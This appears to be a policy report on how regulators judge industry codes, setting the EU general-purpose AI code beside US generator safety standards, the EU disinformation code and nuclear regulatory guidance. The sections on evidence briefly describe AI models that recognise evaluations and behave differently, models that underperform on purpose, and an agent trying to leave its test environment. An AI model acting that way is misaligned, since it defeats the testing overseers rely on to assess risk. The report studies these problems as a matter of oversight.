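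A checklist cannot easily establish whether staff feel free to challenge a risky decision. Under the code, companies should promote "a healthy risk culture". Its examples of evidence, none of them required, include anonymous surveys and the absence of retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities. Soder and Prović point out that earlier drafts included provisions on whistleblowers, while the final text refers to an EU directive that probably would not protect employees in the United States. Many of the people who would first notice a problem at OpenAI or Anthropic work in the United States.

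### Whether the AI Office can make up for the discretion

The best defence of the code is that the AI Office can check companies' choices. Companies must give it their complete frameworks and an almost entirely unredacted Model Report for each model. Martino Lena explains that since August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August. The AI Office can also compare all the companies' thresholds, which no outsider can do, and it chairs a European Commission taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the code consistently.

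The timetable weakens this defence. A company must finalise its framework at least two weeks before it releases a model, and then has five business days to send it to the AI Office. That could leave officials about a week to read a new framework before release. The Model Report can arrive on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The AI Office therefore mostly reviews decisions that companies have already made. It can still order changes, but by then people may have been using the model for weeks.

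The public will see less, because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* describes one part of the Model Report, in which companies set out the principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. If a company leaves this part out of its summary, a researcher who finds the model misbehaving may not be able to tell whether the company intended that behavior.

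The AI Office can correct a bad choice only if its officials are willing to overrule the company. To reject Company B's biological threshold, for example, they would have to explain why it was too high, and B would reasonably ask what threshold would have been low enough. The code leaves that question to the companies. If the AI Office does too, B can follow the code in full and still offer less protection than A.

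## What evidence shows that a code reduces harm?

A gap analysis only compares one text with another, so a regulator needs other evidence to find out whether following a code prevents harm.

It can ask for several kinds of evidence:

- Incident data are records of deaths, injuries, breaches or complaints. They are the most direct evidence of harm, but a new code has no record yet, and the numbers can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the code.
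- Tests show whether a safeguard works under conditions that the tester chooses, which may be easier than real ones.
- Simulations estimate how past incidents would have turned out if everyone had followed the code. They are only as good as their assumptions.
- In a pilot audit, a few firms follow a draft code for some months while an auditor checks whether the rules are workable and whether breaches come to light.
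- Rates of adherence show how many firms or products follow the code. Even an excellent rule prevents nothing if everyone ignores it.

The regulators described so far can approve a code without most of this evidence. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), however, must consider whether an industry standard reduces harm and whether companies follow it before replacing that standard with its own.

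### The American test

The CPSC can set mandatory safety standards for consumer products, but Congress limited this power where an industry already has a voluntary standard for the same risk. As the CPSC's *Safety Standard for Portable Generators* (2023) explains, the agency must then find either that the voluntary standard is unlikely to eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury, or that firms are unlikely to substantially comply with it. The benefits of the new rule must also bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and the rule must be the least burdensome one that would adequately reduce the risk.

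A trade association has to persuade the Australian Securities and Investments Commission that its code deserves approval, whereas the US Consumer Product Safety Commission has to show that an industry's standard is inadequate. To do that, the US commission has to predict injuries, which is much harder than matching a code's clauses to statutory duties.

### Two standards for generators

Portable generators supply electricity during power cuts, and their engines emit hundreds of times as much carbon monoxide as a car. The gas has no smell. Between 2004 and 2021, carbon monoxide from generators killed at least 1,332 American consumers, often because someone had run the machine in a garage or basement.

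The CPSC proposed limits on carbon monoxide emissions from generators in 2016, and two voluntary standards with rules on the gas followed in 2018. The safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories published UL 2201, which limits how much carbon monoxide a generator may emit and requires it to shut itself off when the gas builds up nearby. The Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association (PGMA) published PGMA G300, which requires a shut-off but doesn't limit emissions. Both standards might have passed a simple gap analysis, since each requires the engine to stop when carbon monoxide reaches a set level.

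CPSC staff worked with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal research agency, to compare the standards' effects. They recreated the circumstances of 511 recorded deaths between 2004 and 2012 in houses and similar buildings, using 37 model houses and three detached garages. They varied the generator's size and position and used 28 kinds of weather, running about 140,000 simulations in all. A program calculated how the gas would build up and move through the building. Staff then estimated how many of the 511 people would have died, gone to hospital or escaped without symptoms if the generator had met each standard.

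| | PGMA G300 | UL 2201 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on emissions | None | 150 grams an hour |
| Shut-off level, averaged over 10 minutes | 400 parts per million | 150 parts per million |
| Shut-off level, single reading | 800 parts per million | 400 parts per million |
| Deaths remaining, out of 511 | 69 | Almost none |
| Share of deaths prevented | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| Survivors who would need hospital care | 54 | 3 |
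| Estimated share of generators sold that comply | 30% | 5% |

A generator's shut-off level matters partly because carbon monoxide in the blood keeps rising for some time after the engine stops, so a generator that shuts off late can still poison someone in the next room.

The CPSC published its simulation plan in 2019 and asked for comments. It published *Revisions to the Plan Documented in NIST Technical Note 2048* in 2020 and the results in 2022. Manufacturers could therefore criticise the method before anyone knew which standard would do better. Inviting comments on the method before producing results is good practice for any regulator that expects an industry to dispute its findings.

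Manufacturers still disputed the CPSC's estimates. Champion Power Equipment's *#GenerateAction* (2024), a campaign page by a generator manufacturer, claims that G300 already protects against 98.3% of carbon monoxide incidents. That figure isn't directly comparable with the CPSC's 87%, which counts deaths, but the choice between them matters. Out of an average of 74 deaths a year, preventing 98.3% would leave about one, while preventing 87% would leave about ten.

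The statute does not specify what share of deaths a standard must prevent to reduce the risk "adequately". The CPSC dealt with this by comparing G300 with its own stricter proposal. It estimated that a rule based on G300's approach, even with better reliability requirements, would lead to 372 more deaths over 30 years than the proposal. The proposal would cost about $39 per generator and bring benefits worth about $273. When a statute leaves the required level of safety open, an assessor can estimate how much more harm a better rule would prevent and how much it would cost.

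### What the simulation left out

UL 2201 prevented nearly every death in the simulation, yet the CPSC found that it was inadequate too.

The CPSC used the simulation to learn which limits would save lives, but the simulation assumed that the shut-off always worked. The CPSC therefore also had to compare the standards clause by clause to learn whether the shut-off on a real generator would be reliable. UL 2201 has no rules requiring the shut-off system to survive dust, vibration and damp, to detect its own faults, or to prevent the owner from disabling it. G300 has rules on all of these. The CPSC proposed to combine UL 2201's limits with most of G300's reliability rules, and to tighten some of those rules.

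A recent case suggests that reliability deserves this attention. *Consumer Reports Just Found A Major Safety Issue With This Inverter Generator* (O'Neill, 2026) describes a generator model whose carbon monoxide shut-off was found to fail by Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation.

The simulation also underrepresented generators that ran outdoors, which accounted for 8 of the 511 deaths (less than 2%) but 6% of all recorded generator deaths. Outdoors, the gas may drift into a house without building up enough around the machine to trigger the shut-off. A G300 generator that keeps running is then no safer than one without the shut-off, so the 87% figure is probably too high.

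Physical tests supported this concern. NIST ran two G300 generators in an attached garage with the main door fully open, and neither shut off. One kept going for almost five and a half hours, until it ran out of fuel. By then, anyone in the house would have had enough carbon monoxide in their blood to cause severe headache, vomiting and confusion. The CPSC also knew of one incident in which three people died after a G300 generator was used outside, near a home.

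The CPSC's estimates assume that people would not become less careful. Four manufacturers and trade groups had warned that buyers might think a cleaner generator was safe to use indoors. The CPSC replied that the shut-off would reduce this danger, but it accepted that feeling safer could make people careless and did not quantify the effect.

### How many generators comply

A standard's effect depends on adherence as well as on its content. G300 is weaker than UL 2201, but more manufacturers follow it. If compliant generators were spread evenly among users, G300 would prevent about 26% of deaths at 30% adherence, compared with about 5% for UL 2201 at 5% adherence.

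The industry thought the CPSC's estimate of 30% was too low. The PGMA reported that more than 68% of the generators its members shipped at the end of 2022 had a shut-off that met G300. The CPSC pointed out that these members are a small fraction of all manufacturers, though they account for a substantial share of sales. The Texas Tribune's *Feds advance portable generator safety rule to prevent carbon monoxide poisoning* (2023) reports that the association projected 60% for the whole market by the third quarter of 2023.

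The CPSC responded by repeating its calculation with higher rates of adherence. The benefits of its rule were seven times the costs if 30% of generators already met G300, five times if 60% did, and 3.6 times if 80% did. The rule was worth having at all three rates, so the CPSC could reach that conclusion without settling the argument about adherence. A high rate would, however, make it harder for the CPSC to find that substantial compliance was unlikely, and it would then have to rely on its finding that the standards are inadequate.

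It also argued that deaths had not fallen since the two standards appeared in 2018. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because people keep generators for years, so many of the machines in use were older than the standards. Early death counts are also incomplete. In May 2021 the CPSC had recorded 54 deaths for 2020, and a year later it had recorded 103. A regulator that relied on the early figure might have wrongly concluded that deaths had fallen sharply.

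### An unfinished rule

The CPSC began work on generators in 2006 and still had no final rule in the summer of 2026. According to the CPSC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities*, staff were assessing whether to adopt the two industry standards and planned to send the Commission a notice about the underlying data in May 2026. The CPSC's *Federal Register Notices* lists nothing on generators between 20 April and 6 August. The CPSC has not abandoned the project, though. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that generators are one of only three subjects for which the agency's 2026 fiscal year plan includes new product standards.

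The CPSC now directs buyers to the 2023 editions of both standards. The published simulation used the 2018 editions, so the agency may have to check whether the simulation's results still apply.

Twenty years is far too long for a hazard that kills more than 70 people a year. The simulation explains only part of the delay, since less than three years passed between the draft plan and the results. But when a regulator must prove that an industry standard is inadequate, the industry can contest much of the case, and some of the evidence goes out of date whenever the industry revises its standard.

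### The disinformation code

Nobody decided in advance how to measure the success of the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. Major online platforms and advertising associations drafted it in 2018 at a forum convened by the European Commission. Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first to sign. They promised to act against fake accounts and misleading advertisements, label political advertising, and help users and researchers.

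The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) reviewed the code's results after a year. It used the signatories' own reports, a report by media regulators, a consultancy's study and the Commission's own report on the 2019 European elections. The platforms had acted on a large scale. Facebook disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2019, and Twitter challenged 126 million accounts between January and August. Google took more than 314,000 actions in a year against EU-based advertising accounts for misrepresentation.

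A rise in the number of fake accounts Facebook disables could mean that it has got better at finding them or that people are creating more. To tell which, the Commission would have needed an estimate of how many fake accounts remained and how many people saw their posts.

The European Commission found some real achievements, including the EU's first public libraries of political advertisements. But the first shortcoming listed in *Disinformation*, a summary from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), is the lack of key performance indicators to assess whether the platforms' policies worked. In its 2021 guidance on strengthening the code, the Commission noted that the code also had no appropriate monitoring mechanism and no commitment to give researchers access to platforms' data. Independent researchers therefore had little chance of measuring the policies' effects themselves.

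A stronger code followed in 2022, along with work on "Structural Indicators", which are meant to measure the code's overall effect on disinformation. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2024), which helped develop them, traces the idea to the 2021 guidance. The first code was already about three years old by then. Nobody had used the indicators to measure disinformation before the code began, so later results have no proper baseline.

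In February 2025, the European Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which represents national regulators, agreed to recognise the code under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Recognition took effect on 1 July 2025. The DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and mitigate systemic risks, much as the AI Act does for the most capable models. According to the Commission, full adherence to the code may count as an appropriate way to mitigate risk, and independent auditors check compliance every year.

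According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, both bodies found that the code met the DSA's conditions but also called on the signatories to implement the Structural Indicators. They were therefore willing to give the code more legal weight before the signatories had set up the means to measure its effect.

There is some evidence on whether platforms adhere to the code. EDMO BELUX's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* evaluates what the largest platforms did in the first half of 2024. Agence Europe's *EDMO doubts whether major platforms are really committed to EU Code* reports that most of them were struggling to meet their fact-checking obligations. In March 2026 the platforms published their first reports since the code's recognition, covering the second half of 2025. According to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), these reports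 contain data on how the platforms carried out their measures, and chapters on elections and the war in Ukraine.

These measurements show that the platforms have taken many actions and that several platforms fell short of their promises, but not that Europeans see less disinformation because of the code. The annual audits are an improvement because an outsider now checks what the platforms report about themselves. However, an auditor can confirm that a platform labelled its political advertisements without learning whether the labels changed what anyone believed.

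Researchers could get better evidence by comparing signatories with a major platform outside the code. X is the obvious candidate. It signed the original code in 2018, when it was still called Twitter, but later withdrew. Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* identifies it as the notable exception among the major platforms in 2025. If disinformation fell on the other platforms but not on X, that would be some evidence that the code works, but not proof, because X differs from its rivals in many other ways.

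### Evidence for AI safeguards

The general-purpose AI code has no formal indicators, and the longer the AI Office waits to choose some, the less it will know about conditions in the code's early years. It could start with adherence, which is the easiest to measure. The AI Office already receives Model Reports, so it could count how many models went to outside evaluators and how often companies relied on an exception.

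Showing that a code reduces harm requires a comparison. Suppose a company follows a code by installing a filter to stop people from using its model to develop a biological weapon. A record that the filter is switched on shows only that the company followed the code. Reports that skilled testers failed to get past the filter are better evidence, provided the testers had as much time and ability as a real attacker would. A controlled trial would be better still. The company could give two similar groups of volunteers the same harmless task, which needs many of the skills used to develop a biological weapon, and let one group use the model with the filter and the other use it without. If both groups did equally well, the filter would be having little effect.

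Even a successful trial only partly shows whether a code reduces harm. The CPSC could trace a short chain of causes from an engine to the air in a bedroom to a person's blood. With an AI model, someone has to want to do harm, choose that model, get past its safeguards and carry out the attack. An attacker blocked by a filter that works perfectly might only switch to another company's model, as eSafety expected some offenders to move to smaller platforms.

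The CPSC's practice of publishing the plan first would be useful here. Before running a test, a company could send the AI Office its methods and the result it would count as a failure. That would make it harder for the company to run several tests and report the most flattering one, or to decide after a bad result that the test had been unrealistic.

### Harms too rare to count

If a code halved deaths from generators, the fall would probably be visible within several years, once people had replaced their old machines. But the worst harms from AI may be so rare that a code could halve their risk without any visible change in how often they happen.

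Suppose a certain kind of AI catastrophe would happen on average once in 50 years without a code and once in 100 years with one. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for five years would be about 90% without the code and 95% with it. A regulator that saw no catastrophe in five years would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the code worked, even though the code had halved the rate of catastrophes.

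Tests can miss rare failures. If a safeguard holds in all 300 of 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. At that rate, a safeguard on a model that receives a million dangerous requests a year would fail 10,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real attempts, but attackers will look for methods the testers didn't think of.

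Regulators in other fields get more data by also counting less serious events. Besides the 1,332 deaths from generators, the CPSC estimated that more than 77,000 people received treatment for injuries, about 58 for every death. The nearest equivalent for AI would be near misses, such as an agent trying and failing to leave its test environment. The general-purpose AI code does not require a separate report on each near miss, so the AI Office may be missing some of the most useful evidence it could get.

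A company that looks hard for near misses will report more of them than a careless one. If the AI Office treats a high number as a sign of poor safety, companies will learn not to look. The Office would do better to ask what went wrong each time and whether the same safeguard keeps failing.

### When a model recognises a test

AI regulators have few incidents to study, so they depend heavily on tests of the models themselves. Unlike a carbon monoxide sensor, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

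In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. One model it tested before release usually considered the possibility that it was being evaluated. This weakens the conclusion that an assessor can draw from good behaviour in tests, though it doesn't prove that the model behaved better as a result. A model that never tries to get round its restrictions in a test it has recognised might still try when it treats the situation as real.

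The problem is worst for tests of how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it deceives users or stays within the limits of its task. It also affects tests of ability if a model deliberately does badly. It matters much less for checks that the company has encrypted its files or that a stolen password won't open its servers, because those results don't depend on the model's behavior.

Bad results are usually more informative than good ones. If a model breaks its rules even when it detects signs of a test, the assessor has a clear reason to worry, although the model might take risks in what appears to be a test that it would avoid elsewhere.

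Companies can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of ordinary use. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release, and report separately on cases where it showed signs of suspecting a test. These methods don't fully solve the problem. The AI Security Institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it.

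When evidence is this limited, the outcome depends heavily on who has to provide it. If the AI Office had to meet the CPSC's test and show that the code was unlikely to reduce the risk adequately, it might wait many years for proof while the code stayed in place. If companies have to show that their safeguards work, the same lack of evidence counts against them. The AI Act places the duty to mitigate systemic risk on the companies, which also choose when to release their models. It therefore seems reasonable to require a company with weak evidence to add safeguards or delay release, even if it has followed every measure in the code.

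## What technical capacity does the assessment take?

A company that has to prove its safeguards work will send the regulator a lot of evidence, which the regulator's staff must be able to judge. Few officials have all the skills this requires.

Officials have to read the law closely. For example, noticing that Australia's draft online safety codes left out tourists required careful reading of the statute but no technical knowledge.

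Regulators also have to know the technology well enough to notice when a code leaves out a measure. For example, someone who doesn't know about hash matching wouldn't notice that a file storage code doesn't require it.

Testing claims independently takes equipment as well as knowledge. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, needed a federal research agency's help to compare the two generator standards. For AI, a regulator needs computing power, test software and people who are good at getting a model to misbehave.

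The regulator must also be able to obtain information, because even skilled officials can do little if the company withholds the evidence. The SEC's financial economists could not have checked the clearing agency's dividends without seeing the outside experts' work.

### Staff, contractors and panels

A regulator can employ experts, hire contractors or appoint a panel of outsiders, who usually keep their main jobs.

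| | Cost | Speed | Likely conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | Salaries every year, even when there is little to assess | Quick to start work, slow to recruit | Past or future jobs in the industry; loyalty to the regulator's earlier decisions |
| Contractors | A price for each task, plus staff time to manage it | Months to appoint, then fairly quick | Work for the companies under assessment; hope of another contract |
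| Independent panel | Usually low | Slow, unless members can meet at short notice | Members' research funding, shares or employers |

In-house staff are the best choice for continuous work, and they remember why the last draft failed. Contractors suit skills the regulator needs only occasionally, such as a virologist's for six weeks a year. A panel is better at criticising other people's work than at running its own tests.

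Contractors can't fully replace staff, because someone at the regulator has to define their task and understand their findings. For example, an official who doesn't know the field has little basis for disagreeing with a HAS consultant's report.

### How the NRC endorses industry guidance

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, has engineers on staff who can challenge industry guidance clause by clause. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, often writes guidance on how to comply with the NRC's rules. The NRC can then endorse the guidance in a regulatory guide that lists exceptions for the parts the agency does not accept and clarifies the parts that might mislead.

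An endorsed method is one acceptable way to comply, and an operator can use another if it gives the NRC enough evidence. The EU's general-purpose AI code has a similar legal effect.

One such guide concerns technical specifications, the operating limits in a reactor's licence. Suppose a licence lets a reactor run for 72 hours with a safety pump out of service, and a new analysis shows that only 24 hours is safe. An operator could obey the licence and still endanger the plant. The NRC calls such a limit "nonconservative". Operators typically issue an internal instruction to apply a stricter limit, and most promptly ask the NRC to correct the licence. Some have delayed the request for a long time or wrongly decided that the instruction was enough.

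The NRC had written to operators about this in 1998, and by 2014 both sides wanted more detailed guidance, which the industry offered to write. The NRC discussed the draft with the industry at four public meetings, and the NEI submitted its text, NEI 15-03, in May 2015.

In July 2018 the NRC published a draft regulatory guide that would endorse the second revision of NEI 15-03 with exceptions and clarifications. The NRC's *Dispositioning of Technical Specifications That Are Insufficient to Ensure Plant Safety* (2019), a version for discussion with the NEI, quotes the passages in dispute and explains what is wrong with them:

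| Industry text | NRC staff's response |
|---|---|
| A limit is nonconservative if it does not protect the assumptions or conclusions in the plant's safety documents | Exception: not every assumption needs a limit to protect it, and the assumptions may themselves be wrong |
| The absence of a limit is not in itself a nonconservative limit | Agreed, but the operator may still have to add a limit to solve the problem |
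| Operators should also consult another NEI document, NEI 16-07 | The NRC has not endorsed that document and rejects one of its main concepts |
| No binding rule defines "timely" correction, so the deadline should depend on how much the problem affects safety | The regulations require "prompt" correction, normally by the end of the next refuelling outage |

The first objection is a good example of what technical staff can contribute. The industry's sensible-sounding definition relies on the safety analysis being correct. If the analysis contains a mistake, an operator could have a limit that fully protects a false assumption.

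The last objection required legal knowledge to point to the word "prompt" in the regulations, and knowledge of how plants operate to turn that word into a workable deadline. The staff also allowed more time for corrections that need complex analysis or changes to the plant.

The third objection resembles the European Commission's dislike of undated references in harmonised standards. If the NRC had endorsed NEI 15-03 without comment, operators might have assumed it had also endorsed NEI 16-07.

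The final guide contains no exceptions because the industry revised its text to address them. The NEI submitted this third revision in April 2020. The staff agreed that it addressed the exceptions, removed them and published the draft guide again. The draft received two comments, both in favour. On 7 December 2020 the NRC issued the final guide, which endorses the third revision, according to the NRC's *Licensee Actions to Address Nonconservative Technical Specifications* (2020).

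Written exceptions let a regulator accept most of a text without approving its faults, and they give the drafters an exact list of what to fix. For example, the European Commission could have found the general-purpose AI code adequate except for the rules on "similarly safe" models. Companies would then have known which part they could not rely on, and the drafters would have known what to fix in the first review.

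The NRC's method is slow, though. Five years and seven months passed between the NEI's first submission and the final guide. The delay mattered less than it would for AI, because operators still had the 1998 letter and the problem was an old one. If assessing an AI code took as long, the models it was written for would no longer exist by the end.

Someone also has to pay for the experts' time. The NRC can charge the industry for its reviews, but in this case Wylie, then the agency's chief financial officer, approved the NEI's request for a fee waiver. Regulators with technical skill are still subject to politics. The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, follows a presidential order to reform the agency.

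The NRC still often endorses industry methods with reservations. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* (2026) describes a June 2026 endorsement of an NEI method for evaluating plant changes, subject to clarifications.

### Checking the people who check

Another NRC guide shows how a regulator with limited time can use outside evaluators without simply trusting them. It covers ordinary industrial electronics that a nuclear plant wants to use for a safety function. An inspector can measure a controller's size and voltage, but testing alone won't show whether its software is dependable. The plant also needs a team of specialists to examine how the manufacturer developed the software.

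The NEI proposed that plants rely instead on certificates from independent firms that assess equipment against an international safety standard, IEC 61508. Before endorsing the idea, NRC staff reviewed the standard and the rules for certifying firms. In 2021 they also watched the US accreditation body assess one of those firms, exida. They concluded that certification was reliable, according to the NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items* (2022). A plant that uses the method must itself periodically observe either the accreditation of the certifying firm or one of the firm's certifications.

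The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel, also reviewed the guide. It heard from both the agency's staff and the NEI, and concluded that the guidance was sufficient. The agency announced the final guide in November 2022, less than eight months after it published a draft for comment (NRC, 2022). But talks with the industry had begun in 2016.

The outside certifying firms examine individual products, the staff decided whether to rely on those firms, and the committee reviewed the staff's decision. Each group had a task that suited it. The arrangement worked partly because the certifying firms already had an established standard to apply, and evaluators of AI models do not yet have an equivalent.

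### What the AI Office has

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* takes these figures from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

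Other reports give slightly different numbers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people in late July. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It is unclear how much the two groups overlap.

The EU AI Office has had trouble recruiting and keeping staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) reported that at least two people had left that year for the UK's AI Security Institute. Even a few departures matter because people who can test a frontier model are scarce, and AI companies want to hire them too.

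The AI Office buys much of its specialist knowledge. In 2025 it put out a €9.08 million tender for technical help with AI safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the tender's six lots cover types of risk: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth covers software and cloud infrastructure for testing AI agents.

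The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the tender notice, lists what contractors on the five risk lots will do, although the scope varies from lot to lot:

- run workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds
- build new evaluation tools that only the Commission will have
- fit existing public evaluations into the same framework
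- write a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessments
- carry out complex tests on request, such as red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task
- brief the office regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards.

The private tools may be the most valuable item because it is much harder for a company to train its model on a test it has never seen. Training on a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, can produce a score that overstates or understates what the model would do elsewhere.

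A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the CBRN lot. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) says that the work will last three years and that the other members are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. If all six lots last three years, the tender comes to about €3 million a year, enough for around 20 in-house specialists at an assumed annual cost of €150,000 each. Spending the money on contractors instead gives the office access to the knowledge of whole laboratories in fields where it might otherwise employ one person or nobody.

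Appointing a contractor took at least six months. The tender notice dates from before August 2025, and FAR.AI announced in February 2026 that it had been selected.

The small pool of experts also causes problems. SecureBio had already won a contract for similar evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026). The AI Office gets an experienced contractor, but if SecureBio's tests miss something, the AI Office and the US government may both miss it. The research organisation GovAI recommended a standard format for reporting biological evaluations. It is also a subcontractor on the CBRN lot, and the tender pays for a reporting template. The recommendation seems sound, but the AI Office should remember that its contractors can benefit when it takes their advice.

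The office can also get independent advice. By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Abate supports its work on testing and evaluating models.

A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises both the AI Office and national authorities. Its members serve for two years and cover fields including frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The panel can also prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk.

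Most of this help came too late for the assessment of the general-purpose AI code. When the Commission found the code adequate on 1 August 2025, it had not yet appointed the Scientific Panel, and FAR.AI was not selected until six months later. The Commission would be much better equipped to assess a revised code.

### The power to demand information and test models

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to compel companies to cooperate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers in the order the office would normally use them.

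Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the office can require a company to provide documents and other information, such as its Model Reports.

Article 92 allows the office to evaluate a model itself if the company's information is insufficient or if the Scientific Panel has raised an alert. The office can appoint members of the panel or other independent experts to do this. The company must give them access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, which can include the source code. The office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

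If the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets it require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its global turnover.

The AI Office prefers to begin informally. The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if they are not enough. Dialogue is quicker and probably gets franker answers from companies that want to cooperate. But a company can also use dialogue to delay an evaluation of a model already on sale.

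The office has also launched a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, through which it can learn things that companies would rather not report. These matter because a formal request works best when officials already know what to ask for. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Such teams would see problems earlier, but they may gradually come to think like the engineers they work beside every day.

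### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because it specialises in testing, but it is not a regulator. It can't order a company to hand over a model or fine one that refuses, so it depends on companies' consent and may not get to test a model before release, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

Even so, the institute has tested other models before release and published findings that no company's own report could replace, such as those on monitoring and test recognition. These findings compare models from different developers, which an outside body can do only if several developers give it access.

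The AI Office, by contrast, can demand access, but it has had that power for only four months, so it has had little time to build a testing record. The EU and the UK both belong to an international network that is developing shared approaches to evaluation, according to Christoph, so the office does not have to invent every method itself.

The institute's dependence on consent also creates a possible conflict of interest, since it might lose access to the next model if it criticizes one harshly in public. This risk is smaller for a regulator with legal power to require access.

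The British government has also paid for a review of the institute's methods. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies* values the contract at about £64,000. This is far less than the cost of testing frontier models, and the AI Office could easily afford a similar review of its own methods.

### Is the AI Office too small?

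The advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended that the EU's AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph notes. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the AI safety and compliance units alone, according to Transformer. The Digital Omnibus has given the office more to do, including supervising AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model.

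In an open letter of November 2026, Pour Demain and other organisations argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about, for example, how much computing power they used and how their models performed in evaluations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The total workload may be less daunting than it looks from these numbers. Suppose ten companies each release four of the most advanced models a year, and half of a 40-person unit works full-time on the resulting 40 Model Reports. At 220 working days a year, each report would get about 110 person-days, compared with the few days a HAS consultant has for a standard.

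But the work arrives unevenly, and two companies may release models in the same week. Staff also aren't interchangeable, so a cybersecurity specialist with a free month still can't judge whether a study of pathogen research was realistic. The unit is large enough to read everything carefully, but it probably can't test everything, and in some fields it may depend on one or two people who could leave.

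Contractors can fill many of these gaps. They already have specialist staff, so the AI Office can ask them for a test without recruiting anyone. The outside evaluators that the code requires are a weaker substitute because the company chooses and pays them. The office could make them more useful by adopting the NRC's approach to certifying firms. If officials sat in on a few evaluations, they would learn which evaluators to trust and how much effort went into a reassuring result.

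The information powers in Article 91 are of limited use when a company never ran the right test, because it can send only the evidence it has. Article 92 solves that problem but takes more time.

On balance, the critics are right that the office is too small to verify companies' evidence routinely. With its contractors and legal powers, it can probably still check a few important claims each year thoroughly enough to catch a weak one. Companies would not know in advance which claims it would choose, so they would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

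The thresholds for acceptable risk may matter more than the number of staff, because the code lets companies set their own. The workshops in the tender are supposed to produce thresholds for each type of risk. If the office adopted these as its benchmark, it could tell a company with a lax biological threshold what a reasonable one would be. But the tender notice commits the office only to using them for further work on evaluations.

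## What does approval settle, and what can reopen it?

A company that follows an approved code wants to know how far the approval protects it. The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with this in most detail for harmonised standards.

### How standards became part of EU law

James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. After the builder finished, cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and water. The builder spent about €1.5 million on repairs and sued its supplier. Their contract called for stone that met the Irish version of a harmonised standard, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret that standard. The Irish court also asked whether the Court of Justice had the power to do so, since a private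 organisation had written the text.

In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the Court of Justice of the EU held that it could interpret a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission had published, because such a standard "forms part of EU law". The Commission requests the standard, oversees its drafting and gives it legal effect by publishing its reference, and the essential requirements in the legislation limit what it can contain.

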